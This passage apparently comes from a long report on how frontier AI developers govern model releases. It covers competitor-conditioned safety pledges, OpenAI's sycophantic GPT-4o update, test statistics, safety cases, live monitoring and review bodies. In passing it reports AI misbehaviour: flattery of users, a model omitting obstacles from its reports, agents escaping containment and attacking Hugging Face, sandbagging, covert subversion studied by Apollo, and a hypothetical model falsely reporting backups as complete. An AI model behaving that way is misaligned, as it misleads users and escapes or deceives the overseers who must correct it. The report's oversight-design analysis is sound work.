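A developer may keep to its limits and then see a competitor release a similar model with fewer precautions. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that kind of ability.

OpenAI set itself several conditions for using the provision. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim. OpenAI is not known to have used the provision.

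The company reasons that strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a cyber attack from one company's model, a second company that refuses the same help mostly inconveniences its customers. Holding back might also let the less careful company take over the market.

If developers can lower their safeguards after a rival's release, the least careful competitor influences everyone's standard. Suppose five developers do this, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each could call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would add a full percentage point. A company in a hurry would also decide for itself whether its evidence about the rival was rigorous enough.

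The public announcement may not cover every such adjustment. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. A rival's release could therefore make an ordinary review more lenient without OpenAI invoking the provision or telling anyone.

Anthropic had made a firmer pledge to pause, which it withdrew in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

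Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. It argued that if one developer stopped while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One can see the change as honest, because the company withdrew a promise it no longer expected to keep before anyone relied on it in a crisis. But Anthropic also withdrew the promise before keeping it had led to the harm the company feared.

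Many critics regarded the change as a broken commitment. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant its policy to depend on what rivals did, it could have said so from the start.

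In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It called the goals "not hard commitments" and promised to grade its progress publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals. Public grading puts some pressure on a company, but Anthropic sets both the goals and the grades. It also changes the policy often. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although one of the changes strengthened outside review. Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August 2026.

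OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ in what happens when a company can't tell how careful its rivals are. OpenAI must confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards before lowering its own, so its requirements stay in place when it is uncertain. Anthropic commits to the stricter industry-wide measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them, and otherwise follows its own, weaker plan. Developers reveal little about their safeguards, so they are usually uncertain about one another's. On paper, OpenAI's policy is safer in this respect, though its vague standard of sufficiency removes some of the advantage.

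In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind also said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI has since proposed common limits to keep cautious companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes OpenAI's proposal of 30 November that leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

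### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in a post-mortem on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

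Before release, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked with the model at length, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but no test in the release process measured it.

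OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see problems in the model's behaviour. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test could not have settled the testers' doubt, because it measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like a sycophantic model. A larger trial would probably have produced the same favourable result with more apparent certainty. NASA's managers had likewise preferred figures to an engineer's unquantified worry, although the figures from the A/B test were plentiful and recent.

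OpenAI did not attribute the decision to a deadline, so the case is weak evidence about launch pressure. It is much stronger evidence that good scores can outweigh experienced people's doubts even without any known time pressure. Under a deadline, decision-makers would presumably be even more inclined to rely on the scores, because investigating a vague impression takes time.

The Preparedness Framework could not have helped, because it applies to updates that might plausibly reach one of its thresholds, and OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that staff can measure it. This requirement builds the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described into the framework, because dangers without a good measure receive less formal protection. OpenAI studies some of these dangers separately, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

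Nine days before the update began, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, partly because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found the company's argument unconvincing. But keeping the category would probably not have stopped the update, because the old Critical threshold applied to a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, which is far beyond excessive flattery.

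OpenAI promised six changes to how it releases updates:

- It would approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block it, even without a precise measure and even if A/B tests looked good.
- Some users would be able to volunteer for an earlier round of testing.
- Expert testers' conversations with a model would carry more weight in the final decision.
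- Staff would improve the offline tests and the A/B tests.
- They would also test more thoroughly whether a model followed the company's published principles for behaviour.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change is the most important for management control because it gives a qualitative finding the same formal power as a failed test. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this change. However, OpenAI does not treat every decline in behaviour as a reason to block a release. It released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model omitted obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

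### What a shorter test can miss

Some of the cost of shortening a test can be calculated. Suppose that a fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 sessions with a model, independently each time. The chance that it does not appear in a given session is 0.999, so the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of finding the fault is about 95% with 3,000 sessions and about 39% with 500. A team that can run 500 sessions a week would need six weeks to reach 3,000. If managers allow it one week, the team will more likely than not miss the fault, and its report will contain no sign that anything is missing.

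The formula depends on the number of sessions, not the number of days. This supports OpenAI's claim, in reply to the 2025 report on shorter tests, that automation had made its testing more efficient. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up.

However, a tester or an automated grader also has to recognise the fault. If they notice it only one in five times it occurs, the chance of noticing it in a given session falls from 0.001 to 0.0002. The chance of catching it at least once is about 45% with 3,000 sessions and 10% with 500. Automated tests may do worse on unfamiliar faults, because a grader checks only for what its designers described.

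The sessions also have to resemble real use. A fault that appears only after several hours of conversation will not show up in any number of five-minute sessions. Other faults depend on a particular user's history with the model or on a tool that testers did not connect.

More test sessions would have done little to prevent OpenAI's sycophantic update, because its expert testers had probably encountered the fault already. If a fault is visible in 30% of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten conversations is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The testers needed a better way to identify what bothered them, and a process that allowed it to be weighed against the A/B results.

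### Making a limit harder to move

A developer can fix its thresholds before anyone knows the results, as OpenAI does for its automated tests, so that managers cannot see a score of 52% and decide that the threshold should have been 60%. It also needs to fix the number of attempts, because managers facing a deadline are tempted to retest after a bad result but rarely after a good one. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a test of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55%. The model will still score below the threshold by luck about 13% of the time. If managers keep retesting with fresh tasks until it does, the chance that they get such a score within five attempts is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%.

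The main weakness of preset thresholds is that they cover only dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure. They also go out of date as models and tests improve, so a company has to be able to revise them, but it can then loosen a threshold to let a particular model through. One remedy would be to apply any looser threshold only to models whose testing has not begun. That would not have helped with Astra, where the standard for safeguards was missing.

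A minimum testing period, which OpenAI's framework lacks, would directly limit how much a deadline can shorten testing. Outsiders could easily check compliance, and managers would gain less by scheduling tests last. But a small team might accomplish little even in six weeks. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release, so if the period starts with an early version, the final one may receive only a few days of testing. If every change restarts the period, staff have a reason not to fix faults they find late. A better rule might require both a minimum period and a set number of testing sessions with the final version, and exempt a return to a version the company has already tested.

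OpenAI's promise to let qualitative findings block a launch covers dangers that no threshold anticipated. Its weakness is that nobody can say beforehand which doubts should count. Suppose ten experts test a sound model, and each has an independent 5% chance of feeling that something is wrong. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a company that stopped for every objection would often block a sound model. Requiring two objections would reduce that chance to about 9%, but the company would then ignore a fault that only one tester had noticed. It could instead let a single objection trigger a short investigation and leave time for one in the schedule. Without that time, managers will tend to dismiss doubts that arise at an inconvenient moment.

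Finally, a company could require a signed and published waiver whenever it releases a model that has missed a limit. A signature makes one identifiable person answer for the exception, whoever the company allows to approve it. Publication matters because the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the waivers for the shuttle's booster joint. Publishing the waiver before release would also let outsiders object, although the company might have to leave out details that would help an attacker.

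Waivers can become routine, as those did. The greater weakness is that a company needs a waiver only if it admits that a model has missed the limit. If the limit requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a manager who does not want to sign an exception can conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. The waiver requirement would have more effect if the limit left less to interpretation, for example by setting a refusal rate or a number of hours of expert testing.

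## How do doubts that no test captures reach senior managers?

When a framework requires "sufficient" safeguards, the people who approve a release must judge what is sufficient, and they can only weigh the doubts they hear about. An impression that a model behaves oddly, like the one OpenAI's expert testers had before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, is harder to report to them than a test score, which fits in a table. The person who has the impression may be unable to say what is wrong or how often it happens.

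Each manager along the way decides whether such a doubt is worth a superior's time. Suppose a team lead, a director and a vice-president each pass on 70% of the doubts they receive. Only about a third (0.7³, or 34%) reach the chief executive. Some filtering is necessary, since a chief executive who heard every doubt would have time for little else. But some of the managers doing the filtering may also be responsible for the launch date.

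A doubt can also reach senior managers without changing anything. The two OpenAI employees whose emails Frenkel and colleagues saw had written directly to top executives, who answered that testing had to move quickly. An executive can end an email discussion with one reply. Under interactive control, the executives would instead have had to discuss the employees' reasons at a regular meeting with people who understood the monitoring.

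### Reviews at three developers

OpenAI's most detailed review procedure concerns training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

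*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps OpenAI recommends. After the training team completes its safety case, a colleague writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can block the training run. If staff later discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan for pausing every affected run. OpenAI said it was putting these recommendations into practice and expected to revise them.

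Senior people take part in this procedure and someone has to challenge the assumptions, which are two of the features that Simons looked for. It is weaker on frequency, since a review happens when a run is due to start or continue, not every week. It is also an exchange of documents, at least as described. Writing lets a nervous critic finish an argument, but a busy executive can skip to the conclusion, and nobody can ask the author a follow-up question on the spot.

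OpenAI also reviews models at later stages. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI divided a model's development into research, use by its own employees, and use by customers, and said a model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which it describes as a cross-functional group of its leaders. If the group's review is optional, a doubt could stop with the staff who did the stage review. OpenAI is not known to require a dissent report before a release, so the procedure that allows the most argument applies before a launch date is close.

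Anthropic relies more on its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months under the version of its policy that introduced them. Because this schedule doesn't depend on launches, managers cannot easily put off the analysis until launch week. But a report written in March may contain little about a model that testers first see in May.

A Risk Report can give people something to argue about. In October 2025, before the current policy, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It also published two reviews of the report, one by an internal team and one by the evaluation nonprofit METR. Both broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Readers could see that the reviewers had contested the assumptions, but not whether any executive had taken part in the debate or changed a plan as a result.

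Google DeepMind's safety-case reviews take place only when a model reaches one of the company's capability levels, so they do little to bring senior managers doubts about a model that has stayed below all of them. The company's February 2025 framework names several internal councils that might examine its response to such a model, including an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Google has published little about how the councils conduct their discussions.

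Written policies are a poor guide to what happens in executives' meetings. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, some of them about risk governance. Such a comparison can show which companies have promised a review, but researchers would need to read the minutes or sit in on the meetings to learn whether executives argue about the evidence.

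### Arguing that a release is safe

A test report gives a model's score, and a safety case has to explain why that score makes the release acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, meaning that they do not pose an unacceptable risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as defensible arguments, so their writers must expect criticism.

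Suppose a developer claims that its model, which manages files for business customers, will not cause serious damage by acting without permission. The developer supports this claim with test results showing that the model rarely exceeds its permissions, that a monitor detects when it does, and that the monitor intervenes before anything is lost.

A reviewer can accept every score and still object, for example, that the tests used tidy folders with clear labels, while customers' folders are full of duplicates and half-finished work. With no number to support it, the objection might sound like a complaint about realism in a meeting about scores. Here, though, it challenges a necessary step in the authors' argument, so they have to answer it, run another test or narrow their claim.

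The structure of the argument also affects its strength. If a case depends on five assumptions, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Adding safeguards that back each other up strengthens the case. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if one weakness defeats all three, the figure could be close to 10%, so reviewers should ask whether the safeguards could fail for the same reason.

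OpenAI is letting a team from the evaluation company Apollo Research spend four months examining claims like these, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will study whether models could secretly work against their developers: whether training encouraged such subversion, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question affects the others, because if a model could hide its reasoning, seeing no attempts would be much weaker evidence that there were none.

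Requiring developers to argue for safety puts the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe, as Thiokol's engineers expected before NASA's managers reversed it. But Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response because it gives someone the task of showing that the system is unsafe.

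An appointed critic may still be less effective than a sincere one. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups thought better when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The participants were not engineers reviewing a hazardous product, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that a developer should choose a dissent author who already has doubts, if anyone is willing to admit to having them.

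Staff's willingness to voice doubts became an issue at OpenAI within two weeks of the guidelines, when the company dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but if colleagues believed the researchers, they could become more cautious in dissent reports even if OpenAI's account is true.

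There are also scientific reasons to doubt how well the method suits AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. They then specify the conditions in which it will operate, usually concentrating on its intended use. All of these are hard to specify for a general-purpose model, because customers connect it to tools its developer has never seen and some users will try to misuse it. Long is a doctoral student among safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, so he is criticising methods he works with.

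His objection is weaker for a narrow release. It is easier to argue that a model is safe for 200 vetted security researchers using listed tools than for anyone who pays for access. Writing the case might therefore lead a developer to release a model more narrowly at first, because its staff cannot finish the argument for a wider release.

### How a safety case turns into paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot air duct soon after the aircraft refuelled in flight. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger.

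Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, since the type had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as a document they had to produce rather than a search for hazards. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified, but its representatives gave the customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly.

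The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft formally had an author, a customer and an independent reviewer, but none of them treated its conclusion as open to question. An AI developer could end up in the same position if its managers announce a launch date before asking for a safety case, because everyone would know which conclusion the document had to support. The author of a dissent report might also learn to limit it to two or three objections that the training team can answer quickly.

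The comparison is limited because the Nimrod safety case covered an old aircraft already in service, while an AI developer can start its case before the model exists and use it to change the design. A single accident also cannot show how often safety cases deteriorate. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having the people who run the equipment write them.

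His findings suggest a simple check for developers. A reviewer could ask how many hazards in the draft remain open and which parts of the argument changed because of criticism. If no part has changed in six weeks, either the first draft was exceptionally good or nobody has seriously challenged it.

### Research on interactive control

Simons developed the idea of interactive control in a field study at Johnson & Johnson, then studied companies that its managers regarded as competitors. For his 1991 study of thirty businesses, he drew on about five interviews at each of sixteen companies, averaging two hours each. He found that managers chose among five kinds of system to use interactively. These covered projects, profit plans, revenue by brand, staff development, and intelligence about social, political and technical change, but none existed mainly to report dangers in a product.

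Managers picked the system that dealt with whatever could upset their vision for the business. In companies trying to combine low costs with better products, for example, they personally reviewed new projects every week or every few weeks because they feared a competitor would overtake them technically. If executives at AI developers behave similarly, they will attend to a safety doubt once it threatens the company's strategy, as an attack on another company does. A tester's unease usually doesn't threaten the strategy.

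Simons's framework also links a crisis with managers using several control systems interactively at once. OpenAI's leaders gave more attention to monitoring and containment after July 2026, which fits this pattern. The pattern also gives a reason to expect their attention to fade if a year passes without another incident. However, Simons's evidence came from studying how large, profitable companies formed new strategies.

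In *An Empirical Analysis of the Levers of Control Framework* (2007), Sally Widener used a survey of 122 chief financial officers and a statistical model to estimate how the four levers related to each other, to uncertainty and to firm performance. The levers tended to reinforce one another. Diagnostic use helped managers conserve their attention, while interactive use took up attention.

The demand on executives' attention is the result that matters most for a release decision. An executive who spends an afternoon on testers' doubts has less time for other work, and there is a lot of it in the last weeks before a launch. But one finance officer answered for each firm at one point in time, so the survey cannot establish cause and effect. Widener measured business performance, which might improve while safety gets worse.

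For *People in suits*, Corduneanu and Lebec (2020) interviewed 27 people, from directors to staff with no managerial role, about the health and safety controls at a small British charity that provides palliative care. The charity had said that staff tended to see these controls as "a block to activity". Corduneanu and Lebec found that the charity had suppressed interactive systems and that its controls were inconsistent with each other. This made staff less willing to accept them, which in some cases defeated the controls' purpose.

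Staff at an AI developer might react to a release checklist in the same way if nobody asks them what belongs on it, filling it in and keeping to themselves any doubts that don't fit. This is an inference from a study of one small organisation with no product to launch, and the study looked at whether people accepted controls, not at injuries. Corduneanu and Lebec also cite earlier research by Mundy, who suggested that managers should start interactive discussion before the other controls become fixed. For an AI developer, that would mean debating test limits before adopting them.

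### Alarms that force someone to look

Live monitoring alerts people to a problem without anyone having to raise it. In OpenAI's system, classifiers first check a model's activity as it produces each piece of text. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), possible concerns then go to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to staff.

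Business Today reported that in the incident of 20 September, the system took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Most of the delay in stopping the run therefore came after the review began. An alarm can get a person's attention within minutes, but that person still has to work out what happened and decide whether to interrupt expensive work.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what it had to catch. The September incident was a better test because nobody had planned it.

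False alarms limit how much attention staff can give each alert. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, producing 100 false alerts a day, or about 3,000 a month. If one real emergency occurs that month, the person on call has to take it seriously after dismissing thousands of other alerts. Raising the alert threshold would reduce interruptions but risk missing the emergency.

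An alarm of this kind normally goes to someone on call, not the chief executive, and designers can only set it for behaviour they have thought of. It can still help with doubts that no test captures if someone reads the alerts together, because ten minor alerts about the same odd behaviour may mean more than any one of them. That person needs time to notice the pattern and a way to raise it at a meeting with senior managers.

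### A weekly release-risk meeting

The following design is invented, and no developer is known to use it. A company plans to release a model in eight weeks. Every Wednesday, the chief executive, the heads of research, safety and security, and the product manager responsible for the launch meet for 90 minutes. The safety case's lead author, the dissent report's author, and two people who tested the model that week also attend. The testers choose which two of them go, because a manager might send whoever is least likely to cause trouble.

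Everyone receives the same papers the day before:

- the current safety case, with that week's changes marked;
- test results, with the number of attempts and a list of planned tests that nobody has run;
- a page of odd observations, to which any employee or outside tester can add without a manager's approval;
- serious alerts, and any pattern among the minor ones;
- unresolved dissents, with the date of each.

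The meeting starts with the odd observations, since they are the item most likely to disappear if time runs out. The chief executive then asks the same questions each week:

- What has anyone seen that our tests do not measure?
- Which assumption in the safety case would do most damage if it were wrong, and who has tried to prove it wrong?
- How has the model changed since we collected this evidence?
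- What result would make us move the date?

The last question is easier to answer honestly in week 2 than in week 7. The company writes down the answer so that, if that result appears and the date doesn't change, the executives have to explain why.

| Week | Main business | Decisions the meeting can take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outline of the safety case; proposed limits and tests | Set the limits, choose the dissent author, and keep the date provisional |
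| 2–3 | First results; testers' free exploration of the model | Order a test, open an investigation, or add staff |
| 4 | Dissent report and the authors' reply | Require a change to the model, the safeguards or the argument |
| 5–6 | Tests of the safeguards on a nearly final model | Fix faults, narrow the planned release, or move the date |
| 7 | Complete safety case; results for the final version | Recommend a full release, a limited release or a delay |
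| 8 | New findings and unresolved dissents | Confirm the recommendation, narrow it or postpone |

Suppose a tester writes in week 3 that the model twice reported a backup as complete without checking. The product manager points out that two cases in 300 sessions is less than 1%. The head of safety asks whether anyone has read the other 298 transcripts. Nobody has, because the automated test checks only whether the model finished the task. Those at the meeting assign two people to read 100 of the 298 closely by Monday.

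They find six more cases, so the true rate is probably nearer 6% than 1%. This matters because the developer had planned to let the model delete old files once it had made a backup. At the week 4 meeting, the executives decide to release the model on the planned date without permission to delete files, and to add a test for false reports of completion. If the same doubt had come up two days before launch, they might have thought they could only ignore it or postpone.

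The tester could also have recorded a formal dissent. In this design, the dissenter names the claim in doubt, describes the evidence and says what would settle the matter. A named manager has to reply within a week. Only the dissenter can mark the dissent as resolved, and whoever approves the release receives any that remain open, in the dissenter's own words. After launch, the company keeps every dissent, including the ones it accepted, and later notes whether the feared problem occurred. No frontier developer is known to have published such a record.

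If staff expect blame after an accident, they may file recorded objections to protect themselves, and the executives will stop reading them. Lawyers may warn against writing down anything that could appear in a lawsuit. Some people will mention doubts in conversation that they would never put their names to, so the page of odd observations should accept anonymous entries, even though nobody can ask the people who wrote them follow-up questions.

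The meeting also takes a lot of staff time. If nine people each spend 90 minutes reading and 90 minutes in discussion, that is 27 hours a week, or 216 over the eight weeks. The chief executive's three hours are 5% of a 60-hour week. Separate meetings for three concurrent launches would take 15%, which few chief executives would keep up for long. One meeting could cover all three, with most of the time going to the riskiest model, but someone would have to decide which model that is before the debate.

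A determined executive could use the meeting against the people it was supposed to help. Testers who face hostile questions every Wednesday may soon stop reporting anything odd. One warning sign would be a whole cycle in which the meeting leads to no new tests, no changes to the safety case and no narrower release. The company should not set a target for such changes, because staff would then supply trivial ones. This design also does not prevent the chief executive from launching after listening carefully to a dissent in week 8.

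## Who can stop a release, and whom does the safety team answer to?

A chief executive can listen to every dissenter and still launch a model, unless someone else has the power to prevent it. Review bodies at AI developers differ in how much of that power they have. Managers can overrule a body that only advises. If a release needs a body's approval, it can't happen until the body agrees, whereas a release subject to a veto goes ahead unless the body acts to stop it. This difference matters most in launch week, when reviewers may not have time to finish their work.

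### OpenAI's path to a decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but under the 2025 Preparedness Framework the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members, and OpenAI does not publish how often those leaders have rejected the group's advice. Under the first framework, of December 2023, the group sent its recommendations to the leaders and the board at the same time, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a second-hand summary. This makes it harder for a chief executive to soften bad news before it reaches the board.

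The Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers, which it gained gradually. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. It could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to advise the board on his own company's decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of the reasoning model o1, and OpenAI promised them regular reports on later models.

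The committee's present position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups, has examined whether OpenAI has fulfilled them. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried, that the four-person committee's concerns went well beyond existential risk and could include a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

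The concessions also give the committee a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which releases need the committee's agreement and which go ahead unless it objects.

Kolter has said the committee has used its power. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data before a final review had also ended up delaying models on many other occasions. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the formal delays.

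Kolter's testimony about the delays is unusually good evidence because he gave it under oath. However, the public does not know why the committee wanted them or how long they lasted. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, which could mean that OpenAI respects the committee or that the committee has asked only for delays that were easy to accept.

Not For Private Gain found several weaknesses. The committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, and two who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The advocacy groups had opposed the restructuring, so they had reason to look for faults, but they still rated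 OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases.

Soon afterwards, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. His appointment appears to meet a requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, and it gives the committee another member who can question test results in detail.

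The missing staff matter because people need control over the outcomes they answer for, according to Grote and colleagues, who use "control" to mean both understanding a situation and being able to influence it predictably. A committee that can halt a release has influence, but it may not understand enough to use it if it learns about problems only from the people it oversees. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody did, the committee was answerable for a danger it had no control over.

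OpenAI's two frameworks also give these bodies different roles. The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the group as assessing proposed deployments and making recommendations, but does not give it that responsibility. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks this framework. The company commits to presenting material changes to the framework to the board committee "for oversight" and publishing them within 30 days, but does not promise to wait for the committee's approval.

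### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company applies the policy. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release, but neither body had to approve it. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person checking a release also helped lead the research behind it.

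The Trust consists of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of them. In principle, its directors could replace a chief executive who released dangerous models. The power to elect directors might influence the company over several years, but it is far too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

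Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only if a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. Google's own executives exercise this approval power. For example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council.

Meta's 2025 framework assigned the release decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so its board could hardly stop a release he wanted. Musk's AI company, xAI, planned in its 2025 framework to name a "risk owner" for each major danger, but it is not known to have a separate body that can block a release.

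| Developer | Body | Formal role in a release | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Reviews models; no count of rejected advice |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Approves | OpenAI has delayed and withheld models without naming who decided |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can halt; extent of approval right unpublished | Two formal delays by May 2026 |
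| Anthropic (to February 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve | No known refusal |
| Anthropic (to February 2026) | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision before release; the Trust elects directors | No known intervention |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal governance councils | Approve safety cases for models at a critical level | No known refusal |
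| Meta (2025) | Leadership team | Approves | Meta delayed a Muse model without naming who decided |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Manage particular dangers | None known |

Companies have little reason to announce that a committee blocked a product, so these bodies may have acted without leaving a public record. But outsiders have no evidence that most of these powers work.

### The GPT-4 test in India

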